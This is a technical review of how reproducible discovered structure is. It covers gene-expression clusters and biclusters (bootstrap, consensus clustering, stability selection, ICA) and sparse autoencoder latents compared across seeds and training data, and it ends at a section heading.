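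Even with a good matching method, the overlap between modules has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which depends on module size. Two random modules of 50 genes from a background of 6,000 have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.004, but for two random modules of 3,000 genes it is about 0.33. Von Luxburg shows that clusterings also tend to become less stable as the number of clusters increases, even in data without clusters. One correction is to shuffle each variable separately and divide the original instability by the instability on the shuffled data. As with enrichment tests, however, this shuffling removes the correlations between genes, so the baseline may be wrong.

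### Bootstrapped clustering

Kerr and Churchill (2001), in *Bootstrapping cluster analysis*, took the amount of noise from the experiment itself. Their method works as follows:

1. Cluster the original data.
2. Fit a statistical model that separates each gene's response to the conditions from technical effects, such as differences between microarrays. The part of each measurement that the model can't explain is its residual.
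3. Build a new dataset by adding randomly drawn residuals to the model's estimates.
4. Cluster the new dataset, and repeat many times.
5. For each gene, record how often it returns to its original cluster.

A gene that returns to its cluster 95% of the time is reliably assigned, while one that returns only 40% of the time probably lies between clusters. Despite its name, this bootstrap belongs with the added-noise procedures because it resamples residuals and keeps the conditions fixed. It therefore can't show whether other conditions would have produced other clusters.

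The method also depends on replicated measurements. With only one measurement per gene and condition, a model with a separate response for each gene under each condition would fit the data exactly and leave no residuals to resample.

### Consensus clustering

Monti and colleagues (2003) avoided the matching problem by recording how often pairs cluster together, which doesn't depend on how each run numbers its clusters. Their method, consensus clustering, is mostly used to sort patients or tumours into subtypes, so it usually groups samples instead of genes. For each candidate number of clusters, K, the program repeatedly clusters random subsamples. It then calculates a consensus value for each pair of samples, which is the fraction of the runs including both in which they shared a cluster. In 250 runs that each use 80% of the samples, a given pair appears together about 160 times. If the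 two samples share a cluster in 152 of those runs, their consensus value is 0.95.

According to R-universe's *M3C* page, a perfectly stable clustering gives a matrix of only zeros and ones. Researchers usually display the matrix as a heatmap, in which stable clusters appear as solid blocks, and compare the matrices for different values of K. *Integrated genomic analysis identifies clinically relevant subtypes of renal clear cell carcinoma* divided kidney tumours into three groups because stability improved from two clusters to three but not beyond. Patients in one group had clearly worse survival, which is external evidence for the grouping and more persuasive than the heatmap.

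The same calculation can combine runs that use different random starts on one dataset. A consensus value near one then means only that the algorithm consistently reaches the same answer on that dataset.

### Stability selection for biclusters

Stability selection also limits the expected number of false positives. It runs an existing variable-selection method, such as a regression with a sparsity penalty, on many random halves of the data and keeps the variables that the method selects in a large share of the runs (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008, *Stability Selection*).

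They tested this on 115 samples of a bacterium, using the activity of 4,088 genes to predict how much vitamin B2 it produced. They left six genes intact and shuffled the other 4,082 across the samples, which removed any real link between those genes and vitamin production. An ordinary sparse regression, tuned for prediction, included 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by how often the regression selected them, the top four were all unshuffled. When they also randomly varied the penalty on each gene, all six unshuffled genes ranked above the rest.

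Let p be the number of genes, q the average number that the method selects in a run, and π the share of runs in which a gene must appear. Under certain assumptions, the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With 6,000 genes, 50 selections per run and a required share of 0.8, the limit is 50²/(0.6 × 6,000) = 0.69. With 200 selections per run it rises to 11, so the guarantee is useful only if the method selects few genes per run.

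Sill and colleagues (2011) applied stability selection to biclustering in an algorithm called S4VD. Each bicluster is one pattern in the factorisation Y = XBᵀ + error, with sparse loadings for both samples and genes. The algorithm alternates between selecting genes for the current samples and selecting samples for the current genes. Using stability selection at both steps gives an estimate of how reliably each gene and sample belongs to the bicluster.

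The limit on false selections assumes that the underlying method does no worse than random guessing and that the noise genes are exchangeable, which means roughly that the method has no tendency to select some of them over others. Meinshausen and Bühlmann consider the first assumption harmless. They concede that the second isn't guaranteed to hold for real data, though the limit held up well in their numerical tests. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) calls the assumptions unachievable in practice.

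Co-expression can violate exchangeability. Suppose that 30 noise genes always vary together, and that in one dataset out of ten they resemble the bicluster's pattern by chance. Most subsamples of that dataset will show the same resemblance, so all 30 genes will be selected. This averages three false selections per dataset, more than four times the supposed limit of 0.69.

*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) avoids the assumption by having the limit count selected variables that the underlying method had a low probability of selecting, whether or not they are noise. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) argues that the difference hardly matters, since a variable with an above-average chance of selection is difficult to regard as noise. That may be reasonable for prediction, but a biologist has reason to disagree. If one laboratory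 batch left a consistent trace in 30 genes, those genes would pass in nearly every subsample, and neither version of the limit would count them as errors. The genes do share a pattern, and the guarantee covers which genes belong to it but not whether it is biological.

Correlated genes can also cause stability selection to miss real signals. *Unveiling patterns*, a review of feature selection for single-cell data, warns that the method may fail to distinguish between strongly correlated features. If two genes have nearly identical expression, a sparse regression may select only one of them in each run. If it selects each gene in half the runs, neither will reach a threshold of 0.8. Counting how often the regression selects at least one of the two would solve this problem.

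An algorithm that uses stability selection internally can still give different output from run to run. S4VD is an example, because it also makes random choices. *Classifying human promoters by occupancy patterns identifies recurring sequence elements, combinatorial binding* reports somewhat different biclusters on each run, so the study runs S4VD many times and extracts the assignments that the runs have in common.

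### Repeated independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the closest of these methods to dictionary learning, the family that includes SAEs. It also uses the equation Y = XBᵀ + error, and looks for patterns whose gene loadings are as statistically independent as possible. In expression data this favours patterns in which most genes have loadings near zero and a few have large ones, much as an SAE favours latents that are rarely active. *A comprehensive evaluation of module detection methods for gene expression data* (Saelens, Cannoodt and Saeys, 2018) found that the best of 42 methods were all variants of ICA.

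The most common ICA program starts from random values and can end at different solutions, so researchers often run it many times. Himberg, Hyvärinen and Esposito (2004) developed a procedure for this, called Icasso, for brain imaging, and genomics researchers later adopted it. With 100 runs of 20 components each, it works like this:

1. Run ICA 100 times, changing the starting values, bootstrapping the data, or both.
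2. Pool the 2,000 components and calculate the correlation between every pair. The sign doesn't matter, because reversing both the sample loadings and the gene loadings of a component leaves their product unchanged.
3. Cluster the components into 20 groups.
4. Score each group by its average internal similarity minus its average similarity to components outside it.
5. Keep the most central component of each group.

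A group with an internal similarity of 0.95 and an external similarity of 0.10 scores 0.85. The number of members also matters, because a tight group with one component from each run represents a pattern that ICA finds in every run, while an equally tight group of 20 components represents one it finds in at most a fifth of them.

Saelens and colleagues note that all the top decomposition methods require the user to set the number of modules in advance. A researcher can use reproducibility to choose this number by repeating the procedure with 10, 20, 30 or more components and looking for the point at which additional components stop being stable. The average stability of all components can be misleading, because going from 20 components to 60 may lower it even if the original 20 are still there and just as stable.

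Kairov, Cantini and colleagues (2017) ranked ICA components by stability and looked for a marked change in the resulting curve. They called the number of components at that point the most stable transcriptome dimension. Components above the cutoff were more likely to reappear in independent datasets. Computing more components than this did not ruin the decomposition, but it produced some that depended on small sets of genes. The cutoff is a reasonable default, though a biologist interested in a small pathway might prefer a larger number. With too few components, ICA may combine two processes into one pattern and find that combination in every run.

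### Stable clusters in data without clusters

Şenbabaoğlu and colleagues (2014) tested consensus clustering on simulated data that contained no clusters. In one dataset, about 300 samples were spread evenly over a disc. They clustered it 250 times, using 80% of the samples each time. The heatmaps showed apparently stable clusters, especially when the method was set to find two, three or four. In another dataset, 100 samples formed an evenly spaced square, and four clusters looked particularly convincing, probably because the corners of the square anchored them.

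Overlap between subsamples contributes to this. Two random 80% subsamples share, on average, 64% of all the samples. If a few samples happen to stick out on one side of the disc, most subsamples will include them, and the algorithm will keep dividing the disc in the same place. A new experiment would have different irregularities.

The more realistic test used data from 202 glioblastomas, which an earlier analysis had divided into four subtypes with the help of consensus clustering. Şenbabaoğlu and colleagues generated artificial tumours that kept the correlations between genes but had no subtypes. They described the real data as a sum of patterns, kept each pattern's gene loadings, and replaced its sample loadings with random draws from a bell curve of the same width. For four clusters, the heatmap from a representative artificial dataset was as crisp as the one from the real data. The heatmap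 alone was therefore not evidence for the four subtypes. They may still be real, and two other measures showed more structure in the real tumours than in the artificial ones.

A common rule for choosing the number of clusters is to stop adding clusters when another would add little to the overall consensus. This rule did no better. In the tested examples, it gave four clusters whether the data contained one, two, three or four.

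Şenbabaoğlu and colleagues proposed measuring the proportion of sample pairs with intermediate consensus values, since a stable clustering should have few of them. In their simulations, this identified the number of clusters more accurately than six other methods. However, the R-universe page reports that it is biased towards larger numbers of clusters. In *M3C*, John, Watson and colleagues (2020) found the same bias in Monti's original method, along with many false positives. Their alternative compares the stability of clusters in the real data with that of clusters in simulated reference data. As in the brain-map studies, a reference that preserves the correlations between genes provides a much stricter test than one made of independent random numbers.

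### Why a wrong answer can be stable

More data would not necessarily solve the problem. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, proved that for large samples, an algorithm that tries to minimise some quantity is stable if a single clustering gives the lowest value and unstable if several clusterings tie. This holds whether or not the number of clusters is correct.

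K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, is designed to minimise the average squared distance between each point and the centre of its cluster. For example, a researcher might use it to find two clusters in data that form three tight groups of equal size on a line, at positions 0, 2 and 10.

| Positions of the groups | Cost of merging the left pair | Cost of merging the right pair | Result for two clusters |
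|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 10 | 0.67 | 10.67 | stable |
| 0, 5, 10 | 4.17 | 4.17 | unstable |

Both datasets contain three groups, so splitting either into two clusters is wrong. In the first, merging the groups at 0 and 2 always gives the best clustering score, so every large sample produces the same wrong clustering. In the second, the best scores tie, and small chance differences between samples determine which pair is merged. Instability reveals the mistake in the second dataset only because its groups are evenly spaced. Asking for too many clusters can also give stable results if one group is so much wider than the others that splitting it always scores best.

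The theorem describes an idealised algorithm that always finds a clustering that minimises its objective. Real k-means can stop at a worse solution, which adds instability unrelated to ties. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) also related stability to the number of points near the boundaries between clusters. A clustering with few points there will be stable, but a stable clustering can also have many points there, so stability doesn't prove that there is a gap between the groups.

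A stable clustering may be hard to interpret even if it reflects a real difference. *Immunoproteomic insights into inflammatory diseases of the critically endangered black rhinoceros* used consensus clustering on the proteins in 80 blood-cell samples and found two stable groups, with 44 and 36 samples. The groups did not differ significantly in subspecies, sex, age class or recorded health. They could reflect a biological state that nobody recorded, a technical effect, or an arbitrary division of continuous variation. Further resampling of the same 80 samples is unlikely to show which.

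### When a module does not come back

A module that rarely reappears across runs or resamples is not a secure result of that algorithm on that dataset, and von Luxburg considers it clear that completely unstable solutions should be ruled out. The data may still have structure, though. Suppose the data form four well-separated clusters at the corners of a square. If the researcher asks for two clusters, the result is unstable because the algorithm can split the square horizontally or vertically. Asking for five is also unstable, because the algorithm has to divide one of the four clusters and all four are equally good candidates. If the researcher asks for four, the algorithm finds the same clusters every time.

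The choice of algorithm can also make findings hard to reproduce. *Robust prioritization of genomic features with stability selection* describes an estimator that has proven guarantees for large samples, but its genetic findings were difficult to reproduce on subsamples of the original data. Other methods gave much more reproducible findings on the same dataset.

When runs with different seeds disagree, comparing how well they fit the data can help explain why. If the best-fitting runs all contain a module that the others lack, the search is getting stuck in worse solutions, and the researcher can use more random starts and keep the best. If runs that fit equally well contain different modules, the data and the algorithm's criterion don't determine a single answer, and more starts won't help.

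When a bicluster covers only three conditions, the researcher can keep those three in every subsample and resample the rest. If the bicluster now reappears, it was missing from earlier runs because their subsamples left out some of its conditions. This does not test whether its genes would act together in a new experiment under the same three conditions.

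## Rerunning sparse autoencoders with new seeds and data

Researchers can repeat SAE training in much the same ways as a biclustering analysis. They can change the seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights, or they can change the text from which they collect activations. Most studies of SAE stability change only the seed and follow a procedure like this:

1. Train two or more SAEs on the same layer of the same network, with the same settings but different seeds.
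2. Calculate the cosine similarity between each latent's direction in one SAE and each latent's direction in the other.
3. Pair up the latents, either by taking the most similar counterpart of each or by one-to-one Hungarian matching.
4. Choose a threshold, usually 0.7, and report the share of latents whose partner reaches it.

The pairing method usually matters little. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods and got nearly the same matches, with a Jaccard index of 0.98. The threshold matters more, because with a cosine similarity cutoff of 0.7, two latents can count as a match even if they point about 46 degrees apart.

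### Thirty percent or eighty percent

The best-known result comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026; first released in 2025). Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the same text in the same order, varying only the initial weights. They matched latents once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction, the weights that determine how strongly a latent responds to an input. A latent counted as shared only if both matchings chose the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared about 30% of their latents. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared 42%.

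Adding seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many SAEs were added. Some of the unmatched latents had convincing descriptions, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.87, but its assigned partner in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

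Earlier studies reported more consistency across seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training runs as robust to a change of seed, even though the seed also changed the text sample. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared between runs, but with smaller ReLU SAEs.

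Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, posted in May 2025, argued that high stability is achievable and that researchers should routinely measure it. The paper appeared at the ACL conference a year later as *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Its measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC:

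PW-MCC = (|cos(a₁, b₁)| + |cos(a₂, b₂)| + … + |cos(aₙ, bₙ)|) / n

Here n is the number of latents in each SAE, and the Hungarian matching pairs aᵢ with bᵢ. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80.

That does not mean that the SAEs shared 80% of their latents. PW-MCC is an average similarity, and very different sets of matches can produce the same average, as in these two invented pairs of SAEs with ten latents each:

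| Similarities of the matched latents | PW-MCC | Share at 0.7 or above |
|---|---|---|
| four at 0.95, six at 0.65 | 0.77 | 40% |
| eight at 0.95, two at 0.05 | 0.77 | 80% |

The differences can be even larger in practice. The BatchTopK SAE that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 million tokens had an average decoder similarity of 0.45 to their full-data reference, but only 2% of its latents met the strict criterion that Paulo and Belrose used.

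The choice of metric explains only part of the gap between 30% and 0.80. In one pair of TopK SAEs from Song and colleagues, 83% of the matched latents had a similarity above 0.58, so these SAEs were probably more alike than those of Paulo and Belrose. One likely reason is size, since Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap shrinks as the number of latents grows. Song and colleagues used 16,384 latents, half as many as Paulo and Belrose used on the same model and an eighth as many as they used on Llama.

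Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap increases with longer training and decreases when more latents are active at once. They trained on 8 billion tokens and Song and colleagues on 500 million, so training length can't explain the gap on Pythia. But Song and colleagues tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, which biases their scores upward. The two studies also used different parts of the network.

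The two papers report different results on which type of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most stable of seven types on Pythia. Their standard ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents that matched poorly across runs, which lowered their average stability.

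Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2 agree with Paulo and Belrose. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs in their main experiment and calculated how often each latent reappeared in the other 95, using a similarity threshold of 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They then compared several types of SAE with 16,384 latents on the same layer:

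| SAE type | Average active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

The ReLU SAE was the most stable but reconstructed the activations less well. But better reconstruction does not always reduce stability. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activity threshold for each latent, explained as much variance as the last TopK SAE with a third as many unstable latents.

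### Common features and spare latents

Rarely active latents are usually less stable. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average similarity of matched latents rose from 0.51 for the least frequently active group to 0.96 for the most frequently active. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) offers a mathematical reason. If a network has more features than an SAE has latents, and the features are distributed regularly enough, a well-trained SAE will recover the most common ones. Different runs should therefore agree on those features and differ in how they use the remaining latents. However, Paulo and Belrose found some frequently active latents without a counterpart.

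Having too many latents can also reduce stability. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. The SAEs recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.95, but their similarity to each other (PW-MCC) was only 0.77. With spare latents, each run could represent the same feature with a different near-copy. Having too few latents can reduce stability as well. When they trained SAEs with 80 latents on data with 800 features, similarity to the true directions fell to 0.75 and PW-MCC to 0.60.

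Song and colleagues also cite a theorem under which the dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its latents. It requires exactly k active latents per input, perfect reconstruction, and directions that never produce the same vector from two different sets of activities. It also assumes suitable data consisting of k × C(m, k)² activation vectors, where m is the number of latents. With 16,384 latents and only two active at a time, that is about 36 quadrillion vectors. Fewer may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem shows that a sparse decomposition can be unique in principle, but it doesn't imply that real SAEs should score 0.80.

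### What random directions would score

Every feature in one run has a closest match in another run, even if the features are random directions. The cosine similarity between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

A latent's best match is the largest of N such similarities, where N is the number of latents in the other SAE. The probability that one of them is more than z standard deviations above zero is roughly e^(−z²/2), so the expected number above that point is N × e^(−z²/2). The largest similarity should lie near the point at which this number falls to one:

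N × e^(−z²/2) = 1, which gives z = √(2 ln N)

best random match ≈ z/√d = √(2 ln N / d)

For 131,072 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the result is √(23.57/4,096) = 0.076. The formula slightly overestimates the probability, and a fuller calculation gives 0.07. Random directions would almost never reach 0.7, so chance can't explain the 30% overlap on Llama.

This null assumes that the directions could point anywhere. But activations often vary much more in some dimensions than in others, and most of the directions in both SAEs will lie where the activations vary. If the activations occupied only 400 of the 4,096 dimensions, the best random match would exceed 0.2. With 100 dimensions it would exceed 0.4, and with about 30 it would reach 0.7. An average similarity of 0.4 could therefore be strong evidence of agreement in one layer and no evidence in another.

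Some controls keep more of the real structure. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly rotated all of one SAE's directions together. The rotation kept the angles between its latents but destroyed their correspondence with the other SAE, and no pair then reached 0.7. However, a random rotation can also turn the directions away from the dimensions the activations occupy. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, avoided this problem by training control SAEs on random vectors with the same variances and correlations as the real activations. These vectors resemble the artificial tumours researchers used to test consensus clustering.

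In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived a more exact form of the random-direction null, which came within 0.03% of simulated values. In a small network trained on an arithmetic task, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (20 passes through the data), but the similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73. That score should be compared with the roughly 0.30 that random directions would have scored, a high baseline because the network had only 128 dimensions.

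Liu also found that a common training technique, restarting latents that have stopped responding to any input, can temporarily raise similarity. Similarity jumped to 0.89 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of SAEs trained without restarts. Measuring similarity only at epoch 10 would therefore have given a misleading impression of high stability.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, listed at the 2026 ICML conference, reports a similar delay in SAEs trained with limited computing power on a stored set of activations. Reconstruction could look converged while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of the random value. For example, if random directions scored 0.30, the trained ones would score no more than 0.305. Longer training raised the similarity, but agreement in the latents' activity and effects lagged behind. The study recommends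 reporting reconstruction, similarity relative to a null, agreement in activity on new data, and a test against known features or practical effects. The conference also lists the same abstract as *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, so the two listings are not independent evidence.

### Different latents in the same subspace

Two SAEs can disagree about every latent and still represent the same information. Suppose that part of a network's activity lies in a plane, with points spread evenly in all directions. One SAE covers the plane with three latents whose directions are 120 degrees apart, and a second SAE has the same three axes rotated by 60 degrees:

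| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| Second SAE | (0.5, 0.87) | (−1, 0) | (0.5, −0.87) |

Each SAE can reconstruct any point in the plane with at most two active latents. The first reconstructs the point (3, 0) by activating latent 1 at strength 3, while the second activates latents 1 and 3 at strength 3 each. For some other points the first SAE needs two latents and the second only one, so neither has an advantage on average. Although both sets of latents span the same plane, each latent's best match in the other SAE has a similarity of 0.5, so none recurs at a threshold of 0.7.

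The instability arises because the data have no preferred axes within the plane. If the points instead clustered along the first SAE's axes, a sparsity penalty would favour that SAE, and training with different seeds should produce the same latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of something similar in GPT-2. Unstable latents rarely had individual counterparts in other runs, but together they occupied nearly the same subspace in each run. Their directions were also less spread out than those of stable latents, effectively filling 59–65% of the layer's dimensions compared with 80–81%. Part of that difference may arise because there were fewer unstable latents.

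The GPT-2 subspace is much larger than the plane in the example, since the unstable latents effectively filled 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions. A random 460-dimensional subspace would capture 60% of a vector's squared length on average. Agreement between subspaces therefore needs its own null, and only agreement above that null is evidence of shared structure.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the explanation on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features could point in any direction, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. These 20 were separate features with definite directions, so an unstable subspace may contain real features that the SAE failed to separate. The experiment shows that crowding many features into few dimensions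 is enough to produce instability, but not that it causes all the instability in GPT-2.

On average, the unstable latents contributed little. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable latents and sets of unstable latents four times as large, to compensate for the unstable latents' lower activity. Removing the unstable latents harmed reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much less. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

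They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Latents from this network could still have high description scores, as Heap and colleagues had found with Pythia, but few were stable. Unlike description scores, stability therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one. SAE training alone is unlikely to explain the many stable latents in the trained network, but this does not show that the network uses any particular one of them.

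### More data, or different data

Ghosh and colleagues kept only 1%, 5% or 10% of the available activations and held the number of training steps fixed. The table compares the resulting Gemma-2-2B SAEs with the 500-million-token reference.

| SAE type | Tokens | Encoder and decoder choose the same partner | Both similarities also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
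| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Description scores did not consistently improve with more data, so a researcher can't use them to tell whether training has run long enough to produce reproducible latents. A match in the middle column is weak evidence of a shared feature. In one moderately similar pair, the small-data latent's description was about medical topics, while its partner's was about mathematical expressions and code.

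The SAEs in this comparison may have started from the same initial weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched latents have the same unit number in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely if the initial weights were unrelated. If the SAEs did share initial weights, a latent that changed little during training would resemble its counterpart because both started out the same, and changing the seed as well as the data would probably lower the percentages.

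Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem in another study, which matched SAE latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. They learned that Google DeepMind had started all of those SAEs from the same seed, and suspect the successful matches depended on that shared seed.

Most seed studies have the opposite limitation, since they change the initial weights but keep the text and its order fixed. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their latents easier to match. The published figures for stability across seeds may therefore overstate how stable latents would be if the autoencoders were trained on new text. A stricter test would change the seed, the text and its order together, then change each one separately to find the source of any disagreement.

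More data will not necessarily make two SAEs learn the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the latents eventually align as data grows if one dictionary fits the full distribution best and training finds it. In the example of the plane, every rotation fits equally well, so two SAEs could learn different rotations even with unlimited data.

### Predicting stability from a single run

Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict which latents would recur by examining only one. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on a layer of Pythia-70M, using three seeds and 1 billion tokens. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both other runs.

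| Active latents per token (k) | Latents active at least 100 times in the test text | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97% | 64% |
| 128 | 89% | 56% |
| 256 | 21% | 3% |

At k = 256, most latents had stopped responding to anything. That explains only part of the drop, because only about 16% of the latents that still responded were stable. Another likely reason is that the activation vectors have just 512 dimensions. When an SAE can use 256 latents to build each vector, sparsity hardly restricts it, and many different dictionaries may fit almost equally well.

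Lim and colleagues predicted a latent's stability from six measurements, including how often it is active, how strongly, and how much it contributes to reconstruction. At k = 64, the combined prediction had a ROC AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone.

Neighbour crowding, the average similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE, was the best single predictor, at 0.816. Latents in crowded regions were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region might give each SAE more freedom to choose different directions, as in the plane. They suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that every run has to represent.

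The matches seem to be real, including those in crowded regions. A simpler explanation would be that a latent in a crowded region can easily have some partner above 0.7, whether or not the two represent the same feature. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing the latents' activity. Stable latents and their partners tended to be active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates had a median correlation of at most 0.03.

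The score of 0.869 leaves out latents that matched in only one of the other two runs, which are probably the hardest to classify. Three seeds also give only a coarse measure of stability. A latent that reappears in 80% of runs would match in both other runs only 64% of the time.

A predictor trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, its AUROC was 0.414, worse than guessing, but rose to 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the measurements to suit the new model. Researchers could use such a predictor to screen latents in a familiar family of models, but they would need a few extra seeds to check it on a new family.

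### Are matched latents interchangeable?

Two latents with similar directions and activity may affect the network differently. Li tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two image-processing networks. Li ablated one latent by subtracting its contribution from the activations, recorded the change in the network's output, and then did the same for the latent's partner from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

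Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the SAE. None passed when the second SAE had frozen random directions or when Li shuffled the partners among trained latents.

Li also derived a formula for the disagreement between two latents at the layer where the researcher removes them:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two latents' directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of their activities across inputs, and r is the overall strength of the second latent's activity divided by that of the first. Identical latents have an error of zero. If two latents have the same direction and overall strength but ρ is 0.5, the error is 1, four times the limit of 0.25.

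The formula also shows that the usual threshold of c = 0.7 is lenient. At that value, the error is at least 0.51, even if the latents are active on exactly the same inputs and r has the best possible value. A match at 0.7 is good evidence that two latents are related, but not that a researcher could use one in place of the other. Li's rule for predicting a pass from similarity alone required 0.96 for the decoder directions and 0.71 for the encoder directions.

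The error formula predicted the wrong result for at most 1.3% of the pairs in the first test of each setting. Li added this prediction rule after seeing the main results, but it was also more accurate than similarity on a second sample of latents. The formula doesn't require running the rest of the network, so researchers could use it to screen a large dictionary before testing selected pairs by ablation.

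### Filtering, grouping or training for stability

Gerasimov and colleagues propose filtering latents by their stability across seeds and interpreting only those that recur. Their results suggest that this reduces overall performance only slightly. They pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the most reproducible ones to initialize a new SAE with 16,384 latents. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

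But average performance is a poor guide to the value of rare latents. A latent active on one token in a million barely affects average reconstruction, even if it detects exactly the behaviour a safety researcher wants to find. Song and colleagues warn that preferring stable latents could lead researchers to overlook minority groups, less widely used languages and infrequent behaviours. A researcher could keep the unstable latents as leads for further testing, as a biologist might keep a bicluster that covers only three conditions. Filtering for stability also can't remove mistakes that every run repeats, such as merging two features that always occur together.

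Reporting subspaces keeps information that the filter discards. In the earlier example, a researcher could remove the whole plane from the activations and measure the effect, without deciding which axes are correct. This works well for small groups of latents. A subspace of 450 dimensions is much harder to interpret because it will probably contain many unrelated features, and removing it could disrupt much of what the network does. The researcher also loses the main attraction of an SAE, that each latent can have its own description.

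Another option is to change the training so that different seeds agree more often. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Among latents still in use, the share that met a strict matching criterion across three seeds rose from less than 2% to about 35%. However, about 90% of the latents fell out of use. In one setting, the number in use fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose only from fewer than 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare their SAEs with smaller ones trained without the penalty.

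Their results also show how much stability depends on the details of training, and not only on the model being studied. Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of their latents for Pythia-70M had a decoder similarity above 0.7 across seeds. Lim and colleagues found 64% for the same layer of the same model, with half as many latents.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the encoder with a search for the best sparse combination of latents for each input. Across four vision and language settings, this raised the similarity of directions between seeds by 17.6% and the agreement in activity by 35.9%, relative to the average of six types of SAE. On artificial data with 12,288 true directions in 768 dimensions, TopK SAEs recovered the directions with an average similarity of only 0.18, hardly above the 0.14 or so expected from random directions. The new method recovered them almost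 perfectly. However, it needs more computation, because it solves an optimisation problem for every input, whereas an ordinary SAE needs only one pass through its encoder.

In these artificial datasets, SAEs that agreed more across seeds also recovered the true directions better, with a correlation of 0.90. That supports using stability as a guide when the true directions are unknown. But each dataset came from a single dictionary of random directions, and a real network may not have one correct dictionary.

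Stability also becomes weaker evidence once researchers train for it, just as GO is weaker evidence for an algorithm tuned on it. At the extreme, giving every run the same seed and data would produce a PW-MCC of 1, whatever the latents represented. If a method increases agreement between runs, researchers should therefore test it in another way, such as by checking whether it recovers known features or whether ablating matched latents has the same effect.

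## Replicating modules and features outside the discovery data

Replication tests whether a structure also appears in data, or in a model, that played no part in its discovery. This is a harder test than rerunning a method on one dataset, since twenty runs can all reproduce a pattern peculiar to that dataset. Replication is fairly easy to test in genomics because genes keep the same names across datasets. Latents have no shared names, so a researcher who changes the SAE or the model must work out which latents to compare before checking whether any replicated.

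### Testing a module without searching again

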